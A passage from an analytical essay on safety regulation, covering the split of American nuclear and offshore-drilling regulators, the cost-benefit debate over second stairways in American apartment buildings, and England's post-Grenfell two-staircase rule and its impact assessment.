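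That seems right about the general direction of policy, but a separate agency might have helped a little, because its head could have objected publicly when safety lost out, whereas the director of MMS was responsible for both sides. Carrigan accepts that separation could help if it protected officials from political pressure, but warns that it could bring back the old coordination problems. Carrigan's later book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, describes a cycle in which governments combine functions, split them after a failure and then combine them again.

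### The nuclear regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and for years critics alleged that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress split it, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate agency.

The split dealt with the conflict of interest, but it can't explain all the strictness that followed. In Noll's account, the old commission had already become much stricter once environmentalists could take part in its proceedings. The split also had a drawback. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, Congress had created an advocate for each side and then let one of them decide the case. The new commission, whose job was safety, granted the licences. Whipple and Sunstein complained that the pollution from coal plants that might run in place of a reactor was another agency's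 concern.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 both pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to weigh the benefits of nuclear power. The argument for this is that refusing or delaying a reactor can also lead to deaths, which the body making the decision should take into account. The objection, which persuaded Congress in 1974, is that a regulator that has to care about an industry's growth may go easy on it.

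These arguments conflict less directly than they seem to. A commission can consider what a reactor would do for the public without being responsible for the industry's success, much as a judge can consider a defendant's interests without working for the defence. The danger is that politicians may then judge the commission by its speed, because anyone can count the months it takes to issue a licence, while a small increase in the chance of a serious accident could go unnoticed for decades. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, rewarding the commission for speed would draw effort away from safety even if the law treated safety as equally important.

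### Advising and deciding

Much of the dispute over narrow agencies depends on whether the agency advises or decides. When an English building-control body consults the local fire service, the fire service can concentrate on fire because someone else approves the plans. An American fire marshal who can reject a design has the same narrow expertise but more power. If the marshal ignores the effect on rents, there may be no one later in the process who considers it.

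The argument from rival advocates supports narrow mandates for advisers but not for the decision-maker, who in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory wants the best overall outcome and earns nothing from either side's victory. The argument about measured effort likewise supports having one team study fires and another study housing, but someone responsible for both still has to choose between them.

A narrow body can safely make some decisions if others have already weighed the trade-offs. An inspector who checks whether a door meets a fixed standard doesn't need to consider the effect on rents, provided that whoever set the standard did. A narrow regulator is also less dangerous if a body with wider responsibilities, such as a central review office, can send its rules back.

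However, a body's formal powers can understate its influence. A committee that writes a model fire code only makes recommendations, but it largely decides the rules if councils adopt the code without examining it. A minister who is free to reject a fire service's advice may be afraid to, expecting to be blamed for a later fire. Advice leaves room to weigh safety against other effects only if the person who receives it has a duty to consider those effects and some evidence about them.

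Advisers need protection as well. Some scientists at MMS told a reporter that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks. One said, "You simply are not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact." Those scientists had a narrow job and no power to decide, which is safer in theory. But they worked for the agency that sold the leases. A separate body that could publish its own findings would have been harder to silence, even if someone else still made the final decision on drilling.

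## The second stairway in American apartment buildings

In most of the United States, a new apartment building with more than three storeys must have two stairways. The requirement comes from the International Building Code, the International Code Council's model code for nearly all buildings larger than a two-family house. The second stairway is a better test of whether fire rules go too far than the tables of cost per life saved are. Those tables mostly gave average figures for whole measures, whereas the second stairway is one extra precaution in a building that usually already has sprinklers, fire-resistant walls and an enclosed stairway.

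The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, and the Center for Building in North America, a nonprofit group, published the main American study of the rule in 2025. Pew isn't neutral, since it has lobbied for states to relax the rule, according to News From The States' *States are changing fire codes to make housing cheaper* (2026).

### From a bakery fire to a national rule

In 1860 a fire started in the basement bakery of a Lower Manhattan apartment building and spread up the only staircase, which was wooden and unprotected. The firefighters' ladders did not reach past the fourth floor, and ten people died. New York began requiring a second way out that year, although its first law exempted buildings made of materials that don't burn. European governments generally dealt with fire by forbidding the most flammable building materials.

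At first the second way out was usually a fire escape on the outside wall. Later disasters, such as the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911 and the Winecoff Hotel fire of 1946, strengthened support for second exits, though neither building contained apartments. Fire escapes proved ineffective and hard to maintain. New York banned them in new buildings in 1968, and much of the country came to require a second full stairway.

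New York kept an exception for small buildings. It mainly covers apartment buildings up to 60 feet high, or about six storeys, with no more than 2,000 square feet on each floor. They must be built mostly of steel, concrete or other noncombustible materials, and since 1999 new ones have needed sprinklers. Seattle has had its own exception since at least 1977, and now allows six storeys with up to four flats on each. It permits wooden construction but requires more extensive sprinklers, along with either an outdoor stairway or fans that keep smoke out of an indoor one. Honolulu recently copied Seattle's rules.

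Most other rich countries allow taller apartment buildings with one stairway than the United States does. Pew found that the median height limit for such buildings was 28 metres, or eight to nine storeys, across 34 national codes that set one. England has been tightening its rules and now requires second staircases in tall blocks of flats.

### What the rule does to a small building

A developer in Jersey City, across the river from Manhattan, proposed a five-storey building with 14 flats on a lot 25 feet wide and 112 feet deep. New Jersey's code requires the building to have two stairways with their doors some distance apart, so it also needs a corridor to connect them. Pew calculated that the second stairway and its piece of corridor take up 7 percent of the floor area, and that another 2 percent is corridor that could otherwise be part of a flat. The same building in New York City would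 need only one stairway.

The corridor usually runs through the middle of the building, so most flats have windows on only one side, which makes it hard to fit in several bedrooms. Developers often buy and combine neighbouring lots so that the stairways and corridor serve more flats. That takes time and money, and an owner who can't buy the land next door may build only three storeys, or nothing.

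Contractors and cost estimators told Pew that an interior stairway for a six-storey building in the southeastern United States would cost between $190,000 and $380,000. For a hypothetical $3 million building with 2,000 square feet per floor, Pew calculated that the second stairway adds 6 to 13 percent to construction costs. This is a rough illustration based on a few quotes, and it leaves out land, architects' fees and interest. But California's State Fire Marshal, who has little enthusiasm for changing the rule, reached a similar range. In a 2026 report on three mid-rise projects, the marshal put the second staircase at 7.5 to 12 percent of estimated construction costs, according to LAist.

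A second stairway is a minor expense in a block of 100 flats, which would probably need one anyway. The rule therefore burdens small blocks most. A study of the Boston area estimated that vacant plots within walking distance of public transport could hold up to 130,000 new homes if the city and its inner suburbs allowed single-stair buildings of four to six storeys. The estimate doesn't predict how many homes developers would build.

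### What four deaths can show

Pew and the Center for Building in North America collected reports of 347 fatal fires in New York homes between November 2012 and March 2024, and used city land records to identify those in modern single-stair buildings of four to six storeys. They measured exposure in occupant-years, each equal to one person living in a building for a year.

| | Modern single-stair buildings, 4–6 storeys | All other homes in New York |
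|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4,440 | 763,393 |
| Fatal fires | 2 | 345 |
| Deaths | 3 | 465 |
| Occupant-years | 617,801 | 102,489,392 |
| Deaths per million occupant-years | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Pew found one more death in Seattle, in a building that may not belong in the study because it has three or four storeys, depending on how one counts them on the slope. Pew concluded that a second stairway would not have saved any of the four people who died.

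Four deaths are too few to estimate the risk precisely. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies by chance when the underlying danger stays the same. At the 95 percent confidence level, a count of four is compatible with a long-run average of 1.1 to 10.2 deaths over the same period.

Pew couldn't count Seattle's single-stair buildings, so only the three New York deaths can be turned into a rate. Three observed deaths are consistent with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8, or 1.0 to 14.2 deaths per million occupant-years. Modern single-stair buildings could be anywhere from about a fifth to about three times as deadly as other New York homes. The true range is wider, because two of the three people died in the same fire. Pew is right that the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant,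 but a study of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the death rate about two times in three.

The comparison group is also a problem because it includes old tenements and houses without sprinklers, while the rule's defenders want to know whether a second stairway would make a modern building safer. Pew wrote that single-stair buildings perform at least as well as "their two-stairway counterparts", but it didn't separate modern two-stair buildings from the rest. Its single-stair group may also include buildings without sprinklers, since the notes to its figures describe buildings put up since 1968, three decades before the city required them. New York's record is a poor guide to wooden buildings elsewhere because the city requires noncombustible construction.

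The circumstances of the deaths are better evidence than the rates. A 73-year-old woman died in a fire in a first-floor flat in Manhattan, and news reports mentioned no smoke or flames on other floors. A couple aged 75 and 81 died on the top floor of a Queens building that had been illegally divided into extra flats. Someone there had been using a space heater on an extension cord and sleeping near a lit candle. The fire marshal's report doesn't state where the bodies were, but it doesn't suggest that the couple had trouble reaching the exit. In Seattle, the fire stayed in the room where it began.

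If none of the New York deaths was related to the missing stairway, the 95 percent upper limit for such deaths is about three in 617,801 occupant-years, or 4.9 per million. The records therefore can't rule out that having only one stairway would, over a longer period, cause about as many deaths as all fires did in these buildings.

### A break-even sum

Break-even analysis calculates how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify a known cost, so it can be useful even when there is this little evidence on deaths.

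Suppose a six-storey building has 30 residents, or about 12 flats at New York's average household size, and stands for 50 years, which makes 1,500 occupant-years. At five fire deaths per million occupant-years, the expected number of deaths is 0.0075, or one for every 133 such buildings. If we assume that the value of a statistical life is $13 million, preventing all of those deaths would be worth $97,500 per building, while Pew's lowest estimate of the stairway's cost is $190,000.

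This calculation overstates the second stairway's benefit in two ways. It assumes the stairway would prevent every fire death, including deaths in the room where the fire starts. If it prevented one in ten, the benefit would be less than $10,000. The calculation also doesn't discount deaths that happen decades from now. At a discount rate of 2 percent, even the benefit of preventing every death falls to about $61,000.

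A second stairway that costs $190,000 would have to prevent 9.7 deaths per million occupant-years to be worth its cost, and one that costs $380,000 would have to prevent 19.5. The first figure is about twice 4.9, the upper limit estimated from New York's records for deaths caused by the missing stairway. Pew's small sample therefore weakens the claim that single-stair buildings are just as safe more than the claim that the second stairway costs more than it is worth, which can be true even if the stairway prevents some deaths.

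However, the calculation includes only residents' deaths, not injuries, property damage or the danger to firefighters. Even if the stairway prevented every death, reducing these other harms would have to be worth more than $90,000 per building to make up the difference. The calculation also leaves out some of the rule's costs, including lost floor area and the buildings that don't get built because of it.

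Rare fires that kill many people are harder to account for, because 11 years of records could easily miss them. Suppose a single stairway occasionally leads to a fire that kills ten people, as in 1860. Preventing such fires would justify the cheapest second stairway if they happened about once every million occupant-years, or once every 15 years in New York's 4,440 buildings. At that frequency, Pew's study would have a better than even chance of seeing none. But the average building in the study has only about 15 residents, so a fire would have to kill most of them. That seems very unlikely to happen every 15 years in small buildings of steel and concrete. The records are much less reassuring for larger or wooden buildings.

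### Minnesota's event tree

Minnesota's legislature ordered a study of single-stair buildings up to 75 feet high. The consultants' report, *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues, 2025), used an event tree rather than a count of deaths. An event tree is a diagram that starts with a fire and branches each time a safety feature either works or fails. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that a fire will end that way. The bad outcome in the model was an escape route too smoky or hot to use.

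The comparison covered four designs. Two already comply with Minnesota's code: an eight-level building with two stairways and a four-level building with one. The other two were hypothetical eight-level buildings with one stairway each, one with floors of 4,000 square feet and the other with floors of 6,000.

Almost 97 percent of the risk in each scenario came from cases where the sprinklers failed to release water. The number of stairways made a difference only if the sprinklers failed to control the fire and the doors to both the burning flat and the stairway on that floor were open. In a building with one stairway, smoke would then fill it before residents were likely to have decided to leave, while in a building with two, people on other floors could use the unaffected stairway.

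Most of the benefit of a second stairway probably falls within the 97 percent, not the remaining 3 percent, because the stairway helps only when the sprinklers have failed to control the fire. The flat door and the stairway door must also be open. State fire data suggested that sprinklers release water about 88 percent of the time when needed, so they fail in about 12 fires out of 100. If the flat door were open in half of those fires, and the stairway door in half of what remained, the second stairway would matter in 3 fires out of 100. The figures for the doors are invented for illustration. With the same figures, if sprinklers worked 96 percent of the time, the second stairway would matter in only 1 fire out of 100, which is why better sprinklers are a substitute for it.

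Baldassarra and colleagues found that raising sprinkler reliability to about 96 percent, through better inspection and maintenance, would make both hypothetical buildings at least as safe as the four-level single-stair building that Minnesota already allows. Smoke detectors in the common areas would do the same for the smaller building. These comparisons do not show that the taller buildings would be as safe as an eight-level building with two stairways.

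The study also didn't cover individual behaviour, the fire department's response, or how much risk is acceptable. Firefighters' main objection is about what happens when they arrive.

### The fire services' objections

Firefighters like to use one stairway for their hoses and leave the other for residents. Sean DeCrane of the International Association of Fire Fighters, the main American firefighters' union, told News From The States, "When we take over the stairwell, occupant egress effectively stops." He added that many residents ignore alarms until they smell smoke, so they may still be upstairs when firefighters bring in the hoses, and firefighters will then have to carry or lead them out.

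Pew answered that two stairways often don't work this way in practice. Vincent Dunn, a retired deputy chief of New York's fire department, wrote in 2007 that dividing the stairways between firefighters and residents requires a public-address system to tell residents which one to use, and codes don't require one in buildings below high-rise height. A few years later, firefighters in a Manhattan high-rise propped open a door to the stairway they were using. Smoke got in, and a man who was probably already on his way down died. The code also requires only one stairway to be within 250 feet of a flat, so if that one is full of smoke, the other may be much further away.

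These are good reasons to think a second stairway helps less than its supporters suppose, but they don't show that it is useless. In Minnesota's model, residents on other floors could use the second stairway when the first filled with smoke.

Pew also argued that the usual two-stair design creates a danger of its own, because smoke can fill the corridor that residents need to escape. As part of a series of 19 experiments, Dutch researchers set fire to a sofa in an unsprinklered building with ten flats along a 19-metre corridor. Once someone opened the door of the burning flat, smoke filled the corridor within seconds and cut off the other flats. Single-stair buildings have short corridors or none, though smoke may then reach their only stairway sooner. New York relies on a skylight or window that firefighters can smash to let smoke out of the stairway. Seattle uses fans meant to keep smoke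 out, but they need maintenance and can't maintain pressure if too many doors are open.

Some fire-safety specialists doubt that foreign experience applies to the United States. Valerie Ziavras of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a rival set of model codes, pointed out in 2022 that European apartment buildings use more noncombustible materials and divide their interiors into smaller fire-resistant sections. Pew replied with a study of fires in three Canadian provinces, which found no significant link between wooden construction and fire severity when smoke alarms and sprinklers were present. Pew's argument therefore still depends on sprinklers, which Minnesota's figures suggest fail in about one fire in eight.

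The Dutch record gives the fire services some support. From 2001 to 2008, people in small Dutch blocks with one stairway died in fires at about the same rate as people in the average Dutch home, but they were injured and needed rescue by fire crews more often. Pew's New York study counted only deaths, so it would have missed a similar pattern there. The Dutch government disliked this dependence on rescue but did not want to ban the buildings, because people needed affordable homes, so it asked engineers what else would help. They recommended self-closing doors, which they estimated would reduce the chance of needing rescue by up to 76 percent. A second stairway has to be compared with cheaper precautions like this one, as well as with doing nothing.

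The National Association of State Fire Marshals said in 2024 that single-stair buildings went against "decades of research and investigation validating the need for multiple exits". Pew searched for this research and found some on exit stairs in general, but none on second exits in American apartment buildings. Fire marshals and officials in Austin also warned about the danger of a gunman in a building with one exit. Pew answered that a large two-stair building concentrates more people in one place.

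A recent fire has strengthened the firefighters' case. On 4 May 2026, three people died and 14 were injured in a Manhattan apartment building when smoke filled the stairwell, which was the only way out. The union said the fire seemed to have started on the first floor and spread up the stairs, much as in 1860. News From The States does not report the building's age or whether it had sprinklers, so it is unclear whether the building resembles those Pew studied. If it does, this fire doubles the number of deaths in modern single-stair buildings in New York since 2012, and unlike the earlier deaths, these involved the stairway.

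### Does the rule keep people in more dangerous homes?

Pew claims that the two-stairway rule may increase the danger from fire. New apartment buildings have sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-resistant walls, but 48 states have wholly or partly dropped the model code's requirement for sprinklers in new houses. If the rule stops a small apartment building from going up, the people who would have lived there stay in older, less protected homes. In a later article on state laws, Pew reported that apartment buildings built since 2000 are much safer than the 93 percent of American homes that are not modern apartments.

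The national figures are consistent with such an effect. About 8.3 people per million died in residential fires in the United States in 2022, compared with 4.9 per million a year in New York's modern single-stair buildings. Moving 30 people from average American homes to a building with the lower rate would avoid about 0.005 deaths over 50 years. That is two-thirds of the 0.0075 deaths that a second stairway could prevent at most.

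Pew has shown how requiring a second stairway could increase fire deaths by preventing the construction of safer new buildings, but not how often this happens. New York's figures don't show that the newer buildings are safer, since older housing there had about the same death rate as modern single-stair buildings. The national comparison doesn't separate the effect of the buildings from the effects of their residents and local fire departments. The rule also can't have this effect unless it actually stops a building from being built.

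### The reforms up to December 2026

Legislators have changed the rule faster than code committees usually do. Pew counted 19 states and Washington, D.C., that introduced bills between 2022 and 2025 to study or allow single-stair apartment buildings. Seven states passed laws in 2025. Montana and Texas now allow up to six storeys, Colorado five and New Hampshire four, while Maine was still working on its rules and Hawaii and Maryland ordered studies. Montana's law applies statewide, Texas lets its cities decide, and Colorado has given certain cities until December 2027 to change their codes.

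In 2026 Idaho let local governments allow single-stairway buildings of up to six storeys. Similar bills failed in Illinois, New York and Rhode Island, and Connecticut repealed its 2024 law after fire officials objected. In September, Chicago was considering allowing single-stairway buildings of up to five storeys over the objections of its fire union, according to Firehouse's *Chicago Fire Union Raises Concerns Over Single-Stairwell Buildings* (2026).

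California and Maryland gave the question to different kinds of agency. California asked its State Fire Marshal. CalMatters (2026) reported that the draft report emphasised "the near unanimous feedback from California Fire Departments" against allowing buildings with one stairway to rise above three storeys. The final version said that sprinklers and smoke detectors don't fully replace a second stairway. It recommended a limit of four storeys if legislators changed the law anyway, and a second study before they considered six. The report may have little effect for now, because the state has frozen its building codes for about five years, according to Capitol Weekly's *Firefighters oppose single staircase multi level dwellings*. Culver City had already allowed six storeys in 2025.

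Maryland asked its Department of Labor, which writes the state's building standards, to study single-stair buildings. The department's *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026), published on 1 December, found that these designs could make some projects feasible, particularly on awkward plots. The department recommended a law that would let it write statewide rules for such buildings of up to six storeys, in consultation with the State Fire Marshal.

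At least part of the difference between the fire agency and the broader agency comes from their instructions, rather than from the fire agency's caution. Maryland's legislature had asked for recommendations on how to authorise six storeys to increase the supply of affordable housing, and told the department to consider costs and the safety of existing homes. California had asked for research on standards for buildings above three storeys. The fire marshal did count the cost of the stairway, so a fire agency can examine costs when asked.

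In October 2024 the International Code Council's committee on exits approved a compromise that would change the model code to allow single-stairway buildings of four storeys, with up to four flats and 4,000 square feet on each storey. Committee members said one reason to change the rule was the risk that legislatures would step in. The proposal was meant for the 2027 edition, and in June 2026 it was still awaiting final adoption.

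Congress then gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development a part in the process. The *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, which became law in July 2026, gives the department 18 months to publish guidelines, including model code language, for single-stair apartment buildings of up to six storeys, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Federal Update*. The department must consider fire safety and the effect on construction costs and housing supply, and it may fund pilot projects to test whether the buildings are safe and worth their cost. It must also encourage the International Code Council to add such buildings to its code. The law doesn't override state or local codes, so a city can still require a second stairway.

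## England's second-staircase rule: costs counted and set aside

England adopted a two-staircase rule while American states were relaxing theirs. Developers who have applied since 30 September 2026 to build flats with a storey more than 18 metres up, or about seven storeys, must follow guidance that calls for two staircases. The government adopted the rule even though it had estimated that the costs would be almost 300 times the benefits.

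The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, which made this choice, did not have a single-hazard mandate. It was England's housing ministry and also wrote the country's fire guidance, and one of its stated aims was to balance safety against the supply of homes. The English rule is therefore a good test of whether making a decision-maker count the costs is enough.

### From Grenfell to 18 metres

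On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread up the outside through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. Like many British blocks, the tower had only one staircase. Designers assumed that a fire would stay in the flat where it started until firefighters put it out, so most residents would not need to leave. Approved Document B, the official fire guidance, set no height above which a block of flats needed a second staircase.

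In December 2022, the department began consulting on a proposal to require a second staircase above 30 metres. In July 2023 it announced a threshold of 18 metres instead. Developers put projects on hold while they waited for the details, according to *‘Second staircases’ to be mandatory for new buildings above 18m in England*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The new guidance came out on 29 March 2024 and gave developers 30 months to apply under the old version, then 18 months to start building. They may still propose a tall block with one staircase, but they will probably need a detailed engineering analysis to show it is safe.

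Applications rose sharply just before the staircase deadline of 30 September 2026. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows 17 in July, 34 in August, 64 in September and 6 in October. The regulator attributes the rush to a new levy on development that began on 1 October, but some applicants may also have been trying to avoid the second-staircase requirement.

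### What the department counted

The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities published its figures in March 2024 in its *Impact Assessment on the introduction of Second Staircases in residential buildings* (2024). Its consultants took four typical designs, added a second staircase to each and priced the difference. In one eight-storey design, construction costs rose from £14.0 million to £15.2 million when the developer enlarged the building so that the flats didn't shrink. The increase, about 9 percent, is within the range that California's fire marshal reported.

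The department expected developers to build between 339 and 439 tall blocks a year for ten years. It assumed that 15 percent of those between 18 and 30 metres, and about 40 percent of taller ones, would have had two staircases anyway, and that the rule would change nothing before 2027. On these assumptions, the rule would add a second staircase to about 1,900 buildings.

The total cost came to £2,679.2 million in present value. Construction accounted for £2,424.6 million of this, and floor space lost during the transition added £170.4 million. Delays while developers redesigned their projects added another £43.6 million. Most of the rest was the cost of the time that architects, engineers and others would spend learning the new guidance.

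The benefits were much harder to estimate because large evacuations are rare. Fire services in England attended about 35,700 fires in buildings of four or more storeys between 2010 and 2022, and only four of those fires forced more than 100 people to leave. The department therefore described two kinds of disaster and made assumptions about how often each would happen.

In a major incident, fire spreads out of control and smoke fills the main staircase, trapping people above. Fire statistics showed that about two tall buildings a year, or 1 in 6,750, had a fire that affected the whole building. The department used a lower rate of 1 in 50,000 for new buildings, which have sprinklers and no flammable cladding. Consultants modelled how many people would be trapped with one staircase and with two. The department assumed that a tenth of those trapped would be hurt or killed, and that a tenth of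 these casualties would die.

In a catastrophic incident, fire or structural damage spreads quickly through much of the building and makes the main staircase unusable. The department estimated the chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000,000 per building per year and assumed that a second staircase would save the lives of 5 percent of the residents. It called these figures "judgement-based estimates".

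It valued each death avoided at £2.5 million, each major injury at £275,000 and each minor one at £21,000. In a catastrophe at a tower of more than 50 metres, which has 616 residents on average, a second staircase would save about 31 lives. Those lives and the injuries avoided are worth £104.2 million. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe gives a benefit of about £104 a year for the whole tower.

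Over 70 years, the benefits across all the affected buildings totalled £9.1 million after rounding: £6.7 million from less harm in major incidents, £2.3 million from less harm in catastrophes and £0.2 million from fewer falls during evacuations. The department discounted deaths and injuries at 1.5 percent a year for the first 30 years and costs at 3.5 percent, which made the rule look better than a single rate would have.

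The department's estimate of how many people a second staircase would keep from being trapped in a major incident seems too high for towers of more than 50 metres. Its central estimate is 1,083 people, but the average tower in that group has only 616 residents. The consultants had modelled a 140-metre building, which probably holds many more people than the average. Reducing the figure to 616 would lower the total benefit from £9.1 million to a little over £6 million.

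### How far the rule is from breaking even

Benefits of £9.1 million against costs of £2,679.2 million give a benefit-cost ratio of 0.0034, so the benefits would have to be about 294 times as large to equal the costs. The department's assumptions imply that the rule would prevent roughly four deaths over 70 years, at a cost of more than £600 million each.

The costs far exceed the benefits under other assumptions too. The department calculated a best case, with lower costs, more frequent disasters and more people saved in each. The ratio of benefits to costs rose to 0.0342, so the costs were still 29 times the benefits. Valuing each life at the $13 million used for the American stairways, roughly four times the British value, would also leave the benefits far below the costs.

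The department then did a break-even analysis, which British officials call switching analysis. For the rule to break even, major incidents would have to be about 400 times more frequent than the department had assumed, or catastrophes about 1,200 times more frequent. If both increased together, each would have to be about 300 times more frequent.

England had about 12,500 tall residential buildings in 2020. If disasters struck them at 300 times the assumed rates, about 75 a year would have a major incident and three or four would have a catastrophe. The actual numbers are far lower, even though many of these buildings are older and more dangerous than the ones the rule covers.

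The department also calculated that the rule would break even if residents were each willing to pay an average of £136 a year for 70 years for the feeling of safety. This is the least implausible way for the rule to break even, since some people would happily pay £11 a month for a second way out. But the department's figures imply that in a block of 18 to 30 metres, the second staircase reduces each resident's expected harm from fire by only about 17 pence a year. If residents valued it at £136, more developers would presumably have built one and charged for it, yet without the rule, 85 percent of blocks in that height range were expected to have a single staircase. Buyers may know too little about fire safety for this to settle the matter.

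### Eighteen metres or thirty

Most of the estimated benefit comes from the tallest towers, while the largest share of the cost comes from the shortest.

| Height of building | Cost | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 metres | £1,187.3m | £0.8m | 0.0007 |
| 30–50 metres | £627.0m | £0.7m | 0.0010 |
| Over 50 metres | £864.9m | £7.7m | 0.0089 |
| All above 30 metres (original proposal) | £1,491.8m | £8.3m | 0.0056 |
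| All above 18 metres (adopted rule) | £2,679.2m | £9.1m | 0.0034 |

Lowering the threshold from 30 metres to 18 therefore added almost £1.2 billion in costs and £0.8 million in benefits, or about £1,500 of cost for each £1 of benefit. This last step was much poorer value than the rule as a whole.

A threshold of 50 metres would have kept about 85 percent of the estimated benefit for a third of the cost, but it would still have failed the test by a factor of more than 100. The department didn't include it among the options.

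### Why ministers went ahead

The department wrote that the case for the policy "cannot solely be based on the costs set against the monetised benefits". The responsible minister, Lee Rowley, signed a declaration that the figures were a reasonable view of the likely effects. The form lists the opinion of the Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that checks such documents, as not applicable.

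One of the department's reasons for the rule was public support, including from professional bodies. That support is relevant in a democracy, but it is weak evidence that the rule is worth its cost. People who answer a consultation don't have to say what they would give up, and future tenants are unlikely to answer one. The consultation also proposed a threshold of 30 metres, so support for requiring a second staircase doesn't by itself justify a threshold of 18 metres.

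The government chose 18 metres largely for consistency with Scotland, which already used that threshold, and with the Building Safety Act 2022, which used it to define the "higher-risk buildings" that receive the strictest oversight. A single threshold makes the law easier to follow, but that would have to be worth almost £1.2 billion to justify lowering the threshold from 30 metres. The government could equally have followed other countries, since the median height limit for single-stair buildings in Pew's comparison of national codes was 28 metres.

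The definition may not last either. The government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) records that the public inquiry into the Grenfell fire recommended an urgent review of it. The inquiry considered height alone an arbitrary test and thought the presence of vulnerable residents mattered more.

The department also pointed to benefits it hadn't priced. Firefighters could choose between two routes, which might save lives and property, and residents might feel less anxious. These benefits are probably real, but they would have to be worth about £1.4 million per building in present value to close the gap.

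The department also left some costs unpriced. It estimated that 49,000 new homes a year, almost a quarter of the total, were in buildings above 18 metres, and that 12,000 of these were affordable homes. It expected the rule to make some projects unviable and to lead other developers to build smaller flats or persuade the local authority to accept fewer affordable homes. The department had commissioned a study of these effects, but its assessment doesn't estimate how many homes would be lost or include them in the ratio. A developer who abandons a project because of the staircase loses at most what the staircase would have cost, but the £2.7 billion leaves out the loss to the people who would have lived there.

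Ministers were less willing to rely on unpriced benefits when they considered lifts. The Building Safety Regulator, which oversees tall buildings, had advised them to require an evacuation lift alongside the second staircase for people who can't use stairs, but they declined. Officials noted in the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Equality analysis for second staircases in residential buildings over 18 metres tall* (2024) that the lifts would add £1.3 billion to the cost and that no one could accurately price the benefits. They had other reasons, including gaps in the regulator's research and separate plans to help disabled residents escape. But the department counted the £1.3 billion against lifts after accepting a £2.7 billion cost for staircases, although it had little evidence on the benefits of either.

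In the disagreement over lifts, the division between adviser and decision-maker also worked roughly as its supporters would hope. The safety regulator asked for more safety, and ministers, who have wider duties, granted only part of the request. Cost affected the outcome, but ministers still required the second staircase.

### Disasters that destroy trust

The department's most serious argument was about rare catastrophes. Grenfell affected owners across the country as well as its residents. Those owners learned that their buildings were dangerous, and they faced repair bills, anxiety, and trouble with insurers and lenders. The department mentioned such effects but put no value on them. It also valued 31 deaths in one fire at 31 times a single death, although the public reacts very differently to a disaster than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

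The analysis therefore probably does underprice catastrophes. Whether this rescues the rule depends on how much wider harm a second staircase would prevent.

If each of the 1,900 affected buildings stands for 60 years, the department's assumed rate implies about a one-in-nine chance of a catastrophe in one of them. To make up the difference, the second staircase would have to prevent about £23 billion of wider harm in that catastrophe, before discounting.

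The assumed rate could easily be too low. If we count Grenfell as the only catastrophe among 12,500 tall buildings between 2010 and 2022, the rate was about 1 in 160,000 per building per year, six times higher than the department assumed. The wider harm to be prevented then falls to just under £4 billion per catastrophe, which a national scandal could plausibly cost.

But a second staircase would not prevent the scandal. The department assumed that it would save 5 percent of the residents from death in a catastrophe, and the building would still be destroyed. Much of the cost after Grenfell also came from discovering dangerous cladding on other buildings, which would have needed replacing no matter how many people had escaped. Concern about trust is a much better argument for keeping combustible materials off tall buildings, which England had already done, than for adding a second staircase.

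The case for a second staircase is stronger if people distrust the other precautions. The low odds of disaster depend on builders installing sprinklers, fire doors and safe cladding correctly, and Grenfell showed that builders and inspectors can fail badly. A second staircase still works if the other precautions fail, and anyone can see that it is there. But even if new buildings were as prone to major fires as existing ones, the staircase's benefit in major incidents would rise only to about £50 million.

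### What the Grenfell inquiry found

The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, six months after the staircase guidance. Its main conclusion was that officials and industry had done too little about fire for decades. In 2001 a government-commissioned test had shown cladding like Grenfell's burning violently, but officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. A fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people in 2009. In 2013 the coroner asked ministers to review Approved Document B, but they had still not revised it when Grenfell burned in 2017.

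The inquiry blamed this partly on pressure to deregulate. It found that after the Lakanal House fire, the government's campaign to cut rules on business so dominated the housing department that even life-and-death matters were ignored or put off. It also found that manufacturers had deliberately misled their customers about how their products behaved in a fire. Parallel Parliament's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2025) records that peers returned to weak enforcement when they debated the report, and that one complained that builders could still appoint their own inspectors.

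Before Grenfell, the department behaved like the agency in the earlier model that counts each dollar of other people's costs as four. The campaign against red tape was almost the reverse of a single-hazard mandate, since it gave officials a strong reason to count the costs of a rule to businesses but little reason to count the danger to residents. Anyone who wants safety agencies to give more weight to costs has to explain how they would avoid repeating that campaign.

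The inquiry's findings don't support the second staircase, though. A ban on the cladding would have addressed the danger that killed people at Grenfell, and officials had evidence of that danger 16 years before the fire. The same department neglected a precaution that was clearly needed and later adopted one that was very expensive for the few lives it was likely to save. Noll's theory that regulation is lenient until a scare and harsh afterwards fits this history better than the idea that safety officials always go too far.

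The inquiry also recommended that a single construction regulator take over responsibilities that were divided among several bodies. In December 2025 Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, a housing minister, told the Lords that the government was making progress towards one (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 3rd December 2025*, 2025).

### The cost of waiting

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator. Since late 2023, every new tall residential block in England has needed the regulator's approval before construction starts. Major work on existing blocks, such as replacing dangerous cladding, also needs approval. The regulator checks the design at a stage called gateway 2, which has a statutory target of 12 weeks.

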